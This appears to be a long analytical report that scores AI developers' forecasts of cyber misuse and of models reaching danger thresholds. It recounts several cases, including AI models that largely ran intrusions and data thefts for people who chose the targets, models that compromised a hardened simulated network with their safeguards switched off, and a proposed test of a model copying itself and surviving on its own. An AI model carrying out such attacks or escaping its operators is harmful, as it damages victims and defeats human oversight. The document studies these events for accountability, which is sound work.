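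In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. In November it described a hacking campaign against about 30 targets, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in for a few decisions. Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded, and Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret.

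Some outside experts doubted the November account. Security researcher Dan Tentler told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could. Others complained that Anthropic had not published the technical traces that defenders use to look for the same intruders. Both are good reasons to distrust the 80 to 90 percent figure, which only Anthropic could estimate, but weaker reasons to doubt that the break-ins happened.

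Anthropic's best evidence of a trend in malicious use, beyond individual cases, came in June 2026. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It gives each account a risk score from 0 to 100 based on the user's threat profile, the model's contribution, and the observed or potential impact. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the period to 56 percent in the second.

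Successful attacks did not necessarily rise by the same proportion. Guru and colleagues add the parts of the score instead of multiplying them, so an account can get a substantial score with no known victims. They chose the 832 accounts because they had enough detail about them. They concede that better detection may explain some of the rise. They also saw more requests for help inside networks that attackers had already entered, which suggests a real change in behaviour, but only 54 of the 832 accounts used Claude to spread through a victim's network.

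The telecoms company Verizon used much of the same evidence in its annual report on data breaches. According to the security blogger jcmunera (2026), in *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, Verizon and Anthropic analysed 793 people or groups who had misused Claude between March 2025 and February 2026, and rated fewer than 1 percent of them high or critical risk. If the two samples were scored alike, nearly all the increase that Guru and colleagues found was from low risk to medium.

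The median attacker in Verizon's sample sought help from AI with about 15 kinds of attack step. For the median step, 55 known examples of malware already did the same thing. Fewer than 2.5 percent of observations involved steps with one known example or none. Verizon concluded that AI was mostly helping attackers do well-known things faster and on a larger scale. It cautioned that, given the pace of change, this assessment "might be obsolete by the time this report is finally published", as quoted in TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*.

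These findings are evidence against the prediction that AI would invent new kinds of attack in 2025. But the developers mostly warned that more people would attack more often, which doesn't require new methods.

Companies that investigate break-ins for the victims also saw AI as a minor factor in 2025. *M-Trends 2026* (2026), from Google's Mandiant, draws on more than 500,000 hours of such work. Mandiant did not consider 2025 the year "where breaches were the direct result of AI", and attributed the vast majority to human and systemic failures. Palo Alto Networks' *Incident Response Report* (2026) describes attackers as "still early in their adoption" of AI. Because these investigators start from the victim, they see attackers regardless of which model the attackers used. But they can miss AI use, since a break-in may leave no sign that the attacker consulted a chatbot beforehand.

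### Verizon's 31 percent

Verizon's report also found that attackers got in by exploiting a software flaw in 31 percent of breaches, up from 20 percent the year before. This figure has caused more confusion than the study of Claude users has. The headline of Hackread's *Verizon DBIR* said AI had helped the hackers in all of those breaches.

Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), makes it easy to mistake the 31 percent for a measure of AI-enabled attacks. It attaches the phrase "in an AI world" to the figure, then states that attackers are using AI to exploit known flaws within hours instead of months. But the 31 percent covers every breach that began with an exploited flaw, whether or not the attackers used AI, and the release gives no figure for those in which they did. TechNadu reports that the percentage is a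 share of only the 19,905 breaches with a known way in, leaving out those that arose from mistakes or from people misusing their access.

Underhill (2026), in *2026 Verizon DBIR*, suggests more cautiously that AI contributed to the rise. That may be true, but there are other explanations. The median organisation had 16 flaws to fix from the US government's list of those under active attack, up from 11. Organisations fully fixed only 26 percent of these flaws, down from 38 percent, and the median time to do so grew from 32 days to 43.

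Exploited flaws were also a leading way for hackers to get in before chatbots were useful to them. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that they were the most common entry point in Mandiant's investigations for the sixth year running in 2025, at 32 percent. That run began in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. Mandiant and Verizon see different victims, so this doesn't explain Verizon's 11-point jump, but it does show that exploited flaws can reach a share of around 31 percent without AI.

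Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) came out six weeks after the Mythos announcement, but it covers incidents from November 1, 2024, to October 31, 2025. None of the breaches in the report could therefore have involved Mythos Preview or anything criminals learned from it.

### Attacks that AI largely ran

The evidence from 2026 is much closer to what developers had warned about. In September, Anthropic described misuse it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the cyber operations it described, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed what the AI had stolen.

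| Attackers, as Anthropic identified them | What the AI did | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage group linked to the Russian state | Worked at every stage, from choosing victims to sorting stolen files | More than 20 organisations targeted, mail taken from at least eight, and over 300,000 identity records taken from a North African agency |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | Did nearly all the work in one theft | Data taken from about 200 customers of one software company |
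| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Searched for unknown software flaws, even while its operators were away | About 50 organisations targeted, some of them successfully, and several new flaws found in a major security product |
| One French-speaking hacktivist | Scouted targets and reviewed code through several agents | About 140,000 records taken, including people's political opinions |

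These cases count as harm done, and they are easier to check than the November 2025 case. Anthropic published technical traces for several of them, and Microsoft had described one of the Russian group's methods in July. But the details of what the AI did come only from Anthropic.

The Chinese group's work shows how quickly Verizon's findings were going out of date. In one month, a workflow the group had set up produced more than a dozen possible flaws that the software's makers did not know about. Finding such flaws used to take rare skill. The result doesn't contradict the finding that attackers mostly used AI for familiar steps, because a new flaw is not a new kind of attack.

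Anthropic had thinner evidence for its broader conclusion that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers". The Russian group's methods matched those of a state espionage service, and ShinyHunters already had a record of large thefts. One of the two undergraduates had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. The lone hacktivist fits the claim best. Guru and colleagues give it some statistical support, since an account holder's technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the risk score. The cases show AI letting small groups do the work of large ones, but not many novices becoming capable attackers.

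All the cyber cases involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its more capable Mythos and Fable models, so the harm it recorded came from models about which it had given much milder warnings. Anthropic credits the stronger models' safeguards for the lack of malicious activity it found, but there are other possible explanations. It tightly controlled who could use Mythos, it may have missed some misuse, and weaker models may have been good enough for what these attackers wanted.

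One case suggests that controlling access mattered. A Russian-speaking criminal group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. This is the kind of evidence successful prevention should produce, since a group with criminal intent wanted a stronger model and couldn't get it. The case doesn't show how much more damage the group would have done with one.

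### Testing the Mythos Preview warning

Anthropic's claim that the model was a leap in ability can be checked without waiting for an attack. The most thorough outside review is *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) by Epoch AI, an independent research group. It separates the skill of finding a flaw from the skill of turning a known flaw into a working attack, which the announcement had combined.

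Epoch AI combined about fifteen sets of tests of models' ability to build attacks and estimated that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many tests, yet GPT-5.5's public launch caused no disaster. Epoch AI found that some of those comparisons used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and others used tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

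The evidence on finding flaws is mixed. Twenty-one large organisations reported serious flaws at 142 percent above their 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. By June, Anthropic's partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 serious flaws. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free usage, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending.

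Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily audited piece of software, and raised four false positives. The maintainers had reportedly already run several other AI tools on the code, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than those tools. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated the model as good as elite human researchers. Both assessments can be right, because a model may match the best researchers and still find little in code that other AI tools have already checked.

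SingerLewak's *Anthropic’s Mythos Preview* (2026) points out that Anthropic was keeping many of the flaws secret until the software's owners had fixed them, which is responsible but means outsiders can only partly test the strongest claims. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos on weakly defended networks, so it could not say whether well-defended ones would withstand its attacks.

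The forecast that such abilities would spread is three days into its six-month window. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, which it rates above its High level, but the forecast was about "many other AI companies", and OpenAI is only one.

Nobody has publicly tied a major attack to a Mythos-class model in the eight months since the announcement. That is weak evidence against Anthropic's warning, because Anthropic wrote only that the fallout "could be severe" and made the danger depend on missing safeguards. It is also too early to credit the programme that gave defenders access first. Anthropic described checking, disclosing and patching flaws as the bottleneck, and attackers can still exploit a flaw that a partner has found but not fixed.

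### What company reports miss

As with influence operations and biology, each developer sees only its own users. This leaves a bigger gap than it sounds, because attackers in the September cases combined models from different companies. Some also used access keys stolen from paying customers. The French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, so the activity appeared under the customers' names.

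Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic wrote that the September cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it had found, so they are good evidence of what attackers can do with AI but not of how often they do it. Guru and colleagues' sample is broader, but it also includes only people Anthropic caught and could describe in detail.

The hardest question is how much damage the attacks would have done without AI. In its September report, Anthropic defines uplift as "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI" and looks for it in an attack's speed, scale and depth. In practice it relies on expert judgement, for example that these campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. That is plausible, but nobody compared similar attackers with and without a model.

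If a gang that used to rob ten companies a year robs 15 after adopting AI, the AI assisted all 15 thefts but caused only five. Counting all 15 as damage from AI would triple the estimate of its effect. The scale of an attack doesn't show whether AI contributed either, because attackers could already do enormous damage without it. The 2025 ransomware attack on Jaguar Land Rover stopped the carmaker's production for five weeks and cost £1.9 billion, with no known contribution from AI.

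### Verdicts

| Claim | Deadline | What the evidence reached | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could be misused on a grand scale in cybersecurity (Amodei, 2023) | July 2026 | Harm done | Partly borne out |
| Virtual employees will begin to appear on company networks (Anthropic, as Axios paraphrased it) | April 2026 | Agents at work inside companies, with no count of those that had their own accounts | Partly borne out |
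| Such an agent could hack its employer's systems (Clinton) | None | Harm done by OpenAI's agents, but to other organisations | Cannot be scored |
| Each new model could reach High (OpenAI, 2025) | None | Ability shown in tests | Cannot be scored as worded |
| Mythos Preview is a leap in finding and exploiting flaws (Anthropic) | April 2026 | Ability shown in tests, clearer for exploiting than for finding | Partly borne out |
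| Many other companies will have Mythos-class models (Anthropic) | December 2026 to June 2027 | At least one strong rival | Not yet due |
| The fallout could be severe (Anthropic) | None | No known malicious cyber use of the model | Cannot be scored |

By August 2026, OpenAI had rated several later models High, including GPT-5.6 Sol. It was therefore sensible for OpenAI to plan for that level, although its statement was too hedged to be proved wrong.

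Amodei's cyberattack warning shows why a forecast shouldn't be dismissed before its deadline. At the end of 2025, a checker would have found familiar attacks done faster and one disputed espionage case, and might have called the warning hype. In the remaining seven months of the forecast period, AI ran large parts of several damaging operations.

Whether they amounted to misuse on a "grand scale" is harder to say. The Russian group's haul was large, and the ShinyHunters affiliates reached an airline's systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. But criminals were stealing data in such quantities before AI, and none of the 2026 cases is known to have caused disruption on the scale of the Jaguar Land Rover attack. A reader could call the warning borne out if the phrase means many serious thefts in several countries, but not if it means power cuts or a paralysed banking system.

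Verizon's next annual report should provide a better test because it starts from the victims of breaches instead of one company's users. If it keeps to its usual calendar, it will cover breaches from November 2025 to October 2026, which includes the whole period of Anthropic's September cases.

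## Predictions of when models would reach danger thresholds

A forecast that a model will reach a named capability threshold by a certain year looks much easier to score than a warning with a vague phrase like "grand scale." The developer has already defined the threshold in its safety framework, the year sets the deadline, and the company eventually announces whether a model has reached the threshold. Nobody has to wait for an attack or work out how much AI contributed to it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both made such forecasts since 2024, and those whose deadlines have passed appear to have been correct.

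### Anthropic's third and fourth levels

Anthropic's framework sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the biosafety levels for dangerous germs. Until May 2025, all its models were at ASL-2, the baseline. In April 2024, on The Ezra Klein Show's *What if Dario Amodei Is Right About A.I.?*, the journalist Ezra Klein asked Amodei to guess how far away the next two levels were. According to a reposted transcript, *KleinAmpdei Transcript Truncated*, Amodei said ASL-3 "could easily happen this year or next year" and ASL-4 "could happen anywhere from 2025 to 2028". He added that he could be wrong.

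He discussed the ASL-3 date again at least twice. In late 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he "would not be surprised at all" if Anthropic hit ASL-3 the following year, and would be very surprised if it took until about 2030, though he said the timing was "hotly debated within the company" (*Dario Amodei Anthropic CEO on Claude AGI the Future of AI Humanity*, 2024). In March 2025 he said of ASL-3 at a Council on Foreign Relations event, "We may actually hit that this year" (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*).

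In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections for a new model, Claude Opus 4, 13 months after the first forecast and seven months before the forecast's deadline. Amodei never gave odds, but few people would say "could easily" about something they thought unlikely, so he was right under simple right-or-wrong scoring.

The April 2024 forecast deserves most of the credit. When Amodei made it, he told Klein that models gave only a small uplift over a Google search and that there was no "direct hard evidence" of the danger. By March 2025, Anthropic had judged its latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to be short of the threshold but getting close, and *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company was already preparing stronger protections for the models it expected next. A warning given two months ahead by someone who knows about the next model is closer to advance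 notice than to a forecast.

Amodei later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". That margin would cover the whole window of his ASL-3 forecast, about 20 months.

### OpenAI's High and Critical ratings

On June 18, 2025, OpenAI announced that it expected upcoming models to reach its High level in biology. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* does not say when. The most specific prediction came from Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, who expected "some of the successors of our o3 reasoning model to hit that level" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI exec warns of growing risk*, 2025).

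A month later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution. The forecast had no deadline, so strictly it cannot be scored, but it would have come true under any reasonable deadline. As with Amodei's last restatement, the one-month lead suggests that OpenAI was describing models it could already see.

OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings rose quickly after that. In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High, a level it had been planning for since December. On August 7 it could not rule out Critical for Astra, and on September 1 it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met that threshold. It gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating at launch in November. None of the OpenAI statements above gave a date for reaching Critical, so these ratings are claims about what the models could do at the time, and they earn the company no credit as forecasts.

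### The forecaster as judge

The company that forecasts when a model will reach a danger threshold usually also decides whether one has. Anthropic chose the tests for Claude Opus 4, interpreted the results and set the release date. Its early preparations also made its forecast more likely to come true, because a company with protections ready gives up less by activating them when it is unsure whether a model has reached the threshold.

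OpenAI's evidence on Astra was strong but did not clearly match its own definition of the threshold. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it made a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it built a full attack on a hardened browser and took control of a hardened operating system.

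The definition requires such attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems", at every level of severity and with no human help, or a new kind of attack carried out from start to finish. A browser and an operating system might or might not count as "many", and OpenAI alone decided that the evidence was enough. The opening paragraph of its September announcement describes the threshold more loosely than the definition further down, omitting the severity requirement and adding "with the right tools and access".

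An outside tester, Irregular, found a similar jump. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that in tests against real software and hardware, Astra solved 63 percent of the Easy challenges, compared with 14 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39 percent of the Hard ones, compared with 17 percent. Neither model solved any of the Elite challenges, so someone who thinks "hardened" should mean targets of Elite difficulty could reasonably dispute the Critical rating while accepting all of OpenAI's published numbers.

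### What "cannot rule out" proves

Anthropic's framework requires stronger protections if a model reaches a threshold or if the company has not yet shown that the model is far enough below it. Anthropic applied the protections to Claude Opus 4 under the second condition. In *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company called the step precautionary and provisional and wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed the protections.

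Part of the confusion comes from the label "ASL-3", which can mean a level of danger or the set of protections that goes with it. Amodei had forecast the danger, but Anthropic introduced the protections in May 2025. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published that month, described the announcement as one of the model "reaching ASL-3", though it also quoted the company's caveat. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the article asked how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one that Anthropic was treating as if it had, and whether the distinction meant that Anthropic had technically kept a promise that the article accused it of dropping.

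A forecast's success should count for much more if the model is shown to have the dangerous ability than if a company only switches on its protections. Suppose a warner gives an 80 percent chance that models will have the ability by the deadline, and a sceptic gives 10 percent. A cautious company would switch on its protections 95 percent of the time if the ability is there, and 50 percent of the time if it isn't, because its tests are too weak to rule the ability out. The warner should then put the chance of protections being switched on at 86 percent, and the sceptic at about 55 percent. Seeing them switched on gives a Bayes factor of only 1.6 in the warner's favour, while proof of the ability itself would give a factor of 8. These numbers are invented, but the gap between the two factors will be wide whenever a company switches on protections because it can't rule the ability out.

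News reports often mistake a developer's statement that it cannot rule out a capability for a finding that the model has it. On August 10, 2026, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that Astra had "reached critical hacking abilities", three days after OpenAI had said only that it could not rule them out. OpenAI did not reach that conclusion until September 1, so a registry should use that date for the finding.

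### Definitions and promises that changed

Amodei described ASL-3 differently each time he forecast it. In April 2024 he told Klein it meant a substantial increase in the risk of biological misuse over a Google search, as judged by national security experts. He suggested that Anthropic might eventually settle on a figure, such as AI accounting for 20 percent of the risk of biological attacks. A.Team's newsletter *The Future of AI Is Coming Faster Than You Think* presented this tentative example as fact, stating that the risk "increases by 20% in ASL-3". By March 2025 he was describing ASL-3 in terms of what an unskilled person could do by following a model's instructions. He thought such a model could increase the number of people able to do highly destructive things from tens of thousands to tens of millions.

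The verdict on his forecast depends on which version a checker uses.

| Meaning of ASL-3 | Evidence on models released by the end of 2025 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A substantial rise in biological risk, as security experts judge it (April 2024) | No known public estimate | Cannot be scored |
| An unskilled person can do what now takes a doctorate in virology (March 2025) | Large gains on computer tasks, no significant gain in completing laboratory work | Partly borne out |
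| Anthropic cannot show that the model is far enough below the threshold (May 2025) | Claude Opus 4 | Borne out |

The 2024 forecast looks most accurate under the 2025 meaning of the threshold, which is the latest and weakest, but scoring it that way gives it too much credit. The change in meaning doesn't show that anyone weakened the threshold on purpose. Anthropic could hardly have written a precise test in 2024 for an ability that no model had, and applying protections in cases of doubt is sensible.

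The ASL-4 forecast is even harder to score, because Amodei gave a date for a level that Anthropic had not finished defining. He told Klein that ASL-4 would involve models that greatly increased the military capabilities of states such as North Korea, or that were close to being able to copy themselves and survive "in the wild". Later that year he told Fridman that Anthropic would not specify ASL-4 until it hit ASL-3, and called this a wise decision. It may well be wise for writing safeguards, but it also means the company could define the level after seeing the models the forecast covered. The forecast window runs to the end of 2028, so the forecast is not yet due.

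OpenAI's framework also changed. Its 2023 version listed persuasion as one of four risk categories. In August 2026, OpenAI named biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement as the abilities its models were approaching. Anyone who forecast in 2023 when a model would cross the persuasion threshold might now have nothing to check that forecast against. The 2025 revision, *Preparedness Framework*, counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, so a $10 billion theft carried out with a model's help would not qualify.

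The companies also changed what they promised to do at a threshold. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found in its July 2026 *AI Safety Index* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approached danger limits. The index's reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and said it had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". They criticised Anthropic for retreating from its pause commitments in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and asked it to replace qualitative thresholds with measurable ones.

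Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* cautions that the institute has long pushed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of the seven reviewers share its concerns. This is a reason to discount the reviewers' grades, but it matters less for the finding about pledges, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a published policy.

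Some of the companies justified the change by arguing that if one developer stops and its rivals don't, the rivals gain the lead and the danger remains. By then, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all said they could support a pause, but only if several companies in several countries, including China, joined at the same time under terms everyone could verify.

The reasoning is coherent, but the companies knew about the competition when they made the original pledges. Amodei discussed it at length with Klein in April 2024, and said that pausing could hand others a "huge advantage". Klein replied that he doubted plans that relied on companies holding back later, when far more money would be at stake, and his doubt has held up better than the pledges.

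The thresholds still have consequences. In the weeks after the index came out, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks following the Hugging Face break-in, held back certain larger training runs until August 28, and delayed parts of Astra's development and release. But a company that has promised to stop at a threshold has a strong reason not to find that it has crossed one, and that reason is weaker when the promise is weaker. Declarations from 2024 and 2026 are therefore not equally strong evidence, even when the threshold is worded the same way.

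### The British test of December 2026

The best outside check so far comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, doing so in three of ten attempts. AISI then built harder simulations, working with the security firm SpecterOps on the hardest, Zero Energy. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Zero Energy has strong security controls, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in.

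AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models, and Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports the times and costs.

| Model | Runs that compromised the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
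| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

No human helped the models. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." AISI said the results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models met the Critical threshold.

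The test conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had the models' cyber safeguards switched off, no human defenders were working to stop them, and a setup error gave them more initial access than AISI had intended. The results are therefore much better evidence of the models' ability, which is what the threshold describes, than of what an ordinary customer could do with them. They best fit the second half of the definition, which describes a new kind of attack carried out on a hardened target from start to finish, though a simulated network with nobody defending it is an easier target than a real bank. They add little evidence on the first half, which concerns many real critical systems.

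AISI's independence is good but not perfect. SpecterOps (2026) announced on November 5 that it had joined OpenAI's partner network, five days before AISI began testing GPT-6.2 Astra. A partner might conceivably build a test network that favoured OpenAI's models, but GPT-5.6 Sol, also an OpenAI model, failed every attempt, and a separate government agency had reviewed the design. A bigger limitation is that AISI published its results three months after OpenAI declared the rating. Until then, the public had only OpenAI's judgement and partial outside evidence, such as Irregular's.

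### Rules for scoring threshold forecasts

A registry can avoid most of these problems if it settles the following points when it records the forecast:

- Archive the definition in force on that day and score the forecast against it, whatever the company publishes later. If no definition exists, use the speaker's own description from the same occasion.
- Name an outside resolver with access to the model and no commercial tie to the developer. Until that resolver has reported, leave the verdict open, even if the company has declared the threshold met.
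- Record "cannot rule out", "treated as" and "meets" as separate events. Only the last can confirm a forecast about ability.
- Fix the test conditions, including whether safeguards are on, whether anyone defends the target, and how much time and money the model may use.
- Note how far ahead the forecast was made, and score those with a lead of less than about six months separately.
- Log what the company had promised to do at the threshold, with the date of any change.

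The second rule is the hardest to follow. Biology has no equivalent of Zero Energy, a simulated network that a model can break into without doing harm, because a realistic test of weapon-making could itself be dangerous. An outside resolver for biology would have to rely on harmless substitutes and slow controlled trials.

Amodei's ASL-4 forecast has two years left, so a checker can apply the rules to it now. A fair version would be: "By December 31, 2028, a government testing institute will report that an AI model, with its safeguards off, copied itself to an outside computer and kept running there for a month without human help." This covers only part of what he described to Klein, and the one-month requirement is the checker's choice. It is also slightly stricter than his forecast, since he said such models would be "pretty close" to surviving on their own.

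## Judging a precaution by what was known at the time

In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 without knowing whether the model needed them. A forecast score can't show whether that was sensible. Buying fire insurance isn't a mistake just because there is never a fire, and a developer that holds back a model may have chosen well even if the model would have done no harm. The standard is ex ante reasonableness, meaning whether a decision was sound given what the decision-maker could have known at the time. That is hard to judge afterwards, because knowing the outcome changes how people see the earlier situation.

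### What knowing the outcome does to judgement

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students 150-word accounts of unfamiliar events, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Each account came with four possible endings. Fischhoff told one group nothing about which ending had happened, and told each of four other groups that a different ending was the true one. He then asked everyone how probable each ending had been, given the account. Students who were told no ending gave a British victory a 34 percent chance, while those told the British had won gave it 57 percent. Being told an ending raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

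Trying to ignore the ending barely helped. Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as if they did not know it, and the gap was still 9.2 points. When 94 others guessed what uninformed students had answered, the gap was 8.7 points. The ending also changed which facts seemed important. Students who thought the British had won gave more weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution after early defeats. Readers of the 2019 GPT-2 debate face a similar problem today, because knowing that criminals ignored the model makes complaints about its rambling text look decisive.

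FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an index of replication studies, lists one successful replication of the experiment, with 890 participants, and two failures. In one of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (2025), Seda and colleagues tested 431 people in Brazil and found only a small effect after pooling all their comparisons. The bias may be weaker than the 1975 results suggest, at least for obscure events that readers have no feelings about.

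Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision by its result instead of by the information available at the time. Unlike hindsight bias, which distorts people's estimates of how likely the result was, it can occur even when the judge knows the odds. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) described to 20 students a 55-year-old man with chest pain whose doctor chose a bypass operation. The students were told that the operation would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70 but that 8 percent of patients died from it. They rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the doctor had known the same things in both versions. Eight of the students were asked whether outcomes should count, and seven said no, though all seven had shown the bias.

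Another of their experiments more closely resembles a precaution that no disaster followed. A man could take $200 for certain or an 80 percent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students gave him 15.1 for taking the sure money if they learned that the gamble would have lost, and 9.3 if it would have won. A developer that withholds a model is like the man who takes the sure money. If similar models later prove harmless, observers learn that releasing the model would have turned out well, and they rate the developer lower for withholding it.

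This finding has held up better than Fischhoff's. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the medical experiment with 692 people and found a larger effect than the original. The effect appeared even among participants who said outcomes should not count.

### When a precaution is worth taking

A precaution is worthwhile when

probability of harm × size of harm × share of the harm prevented > cost of the precaution

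Suppose a harm would do 100 units of damage, and a precaution costs 1 unit and prevents 20 percent of that damage. The precaution saves 20 units if the harm is coming, so it is worth taking when the chance of harm is above 5 percent. Someone who had good reason to put the chance at 6 percent should act, even though the precaution will turn out to have been unnecessary 94 times out of 100.

American negligence law has a similar test, which Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944, a barge broke loose in New York Harbor, hit a tanker's propeller and sank with its cargo. Hand reasoned that an owner is liable for omitting a precaution if the burden of adequate precautions (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the injury it would cause (L). The probability rises when a storm threatens or the harbour is crowded. The burden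 includes the burden on people, such as the barge's attendant, for whom Hand said the barge must not be a prison.

Hand's formula has no term for the share of the harm a precaution would prevent, but his ruling took account of it. The barge's attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. If he had been aboard, he could not have stopped the barge from breaking loose, because two men from a tug had just adjusted its lines and would have ignored his protests. But he could have reported the leak, and nearby tugs had pumps that would have kept the barge afloat. Hand therefore reduced the owner's compensation for the sinking but not for the collision.

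The rule so far treats every choice as final. Releasing a model's parameters is final because nobody can recall downloaded copies, but a developer can end a delay at any time. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) studies the same imbalance in activities that damage the environment and concludes that uncertainty about the damage can justify restricting them. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* defines the benefit of waiting as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

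Suppose a full release gains 10 if the model is harmless and loses 100 if it is dangerous, and the chance of danger is 5 percent. Releasing now is worth 4.5 on average (0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100), so an ordinary comparison favours release. But if a delay loses 1 and reveals whether the model is dangerous, the developer can release it only if it is harmless, and the average rises to 8.5. If the delay reveals nothing and the developer releases anyway, the average falls to 3.5. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, states that postponing a decision has value only if the decision-maker learns by waiting and can still choose afterwards. A developer that withholds a model therefore needs a plan for learning more about its danger, and loses most of the benefit of waiting once someone else publishes an equivalent.

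### The arguments of February 2019

To judge OpenAI's nine-month delay of the full GPT-2, a checker can use only what people knew in 2019. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, had helped develop methods behind such models and set out a case for release the day after the announcement. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, Howard (2019) estimated that anyone could train a copy in a month for about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error, or in ten months for about $20,000.

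Withholding the model would keep it from small organisations but not from a foreign government, which Howard thought the most likely serious abuser. It would also keep the model from many of the people who would have to build defences against it. But Howard valued the "breathing room" of at least a couple of months before a copy appeared, and compared it to the custom among security researchers of helping people prepare for a software flaw before publishing the details. He was sure someone would misuse the model, but wrote "Frankly, I don't know" about whether OpenAI should release it.

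Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, made the case for withholding GPT-2 in reply to an open letter urging its release. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, published in The Gradient, is mainly about fake grassroots support, in which one operator floods a debate with short posts from invented people. GPT-2's lapses in logic would hardly show in posts that short. Zelikman also answered researchers who dismissed the model as nothing new. GPT-2's error measure was 8.6 on a test of predicting a word from a long passage, compared with 99 for the best earlier system.

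Zelikman agreed with Howard that the barrier would not last, and expected a public copy within a few months. He conceded that the governments and companies with most to gain could build their own. He still defended refusing to publish, because it would give lawmakers some time to respond and let researchers practise release norms on "lower-consequence examples" before harder cases arose.

Howard and Zelikman therefore disagreed less than their positions suggest. Both expected copies soon and thought that the richest misusers would get the technology anyway. Howard worried more about what defenders would lose, and Zelikman more about what the field would learn to do. Later that month, the digital-rights group EFF separately argued that hinting at dangers without backing them up was risky, whether or not withholding was correct.

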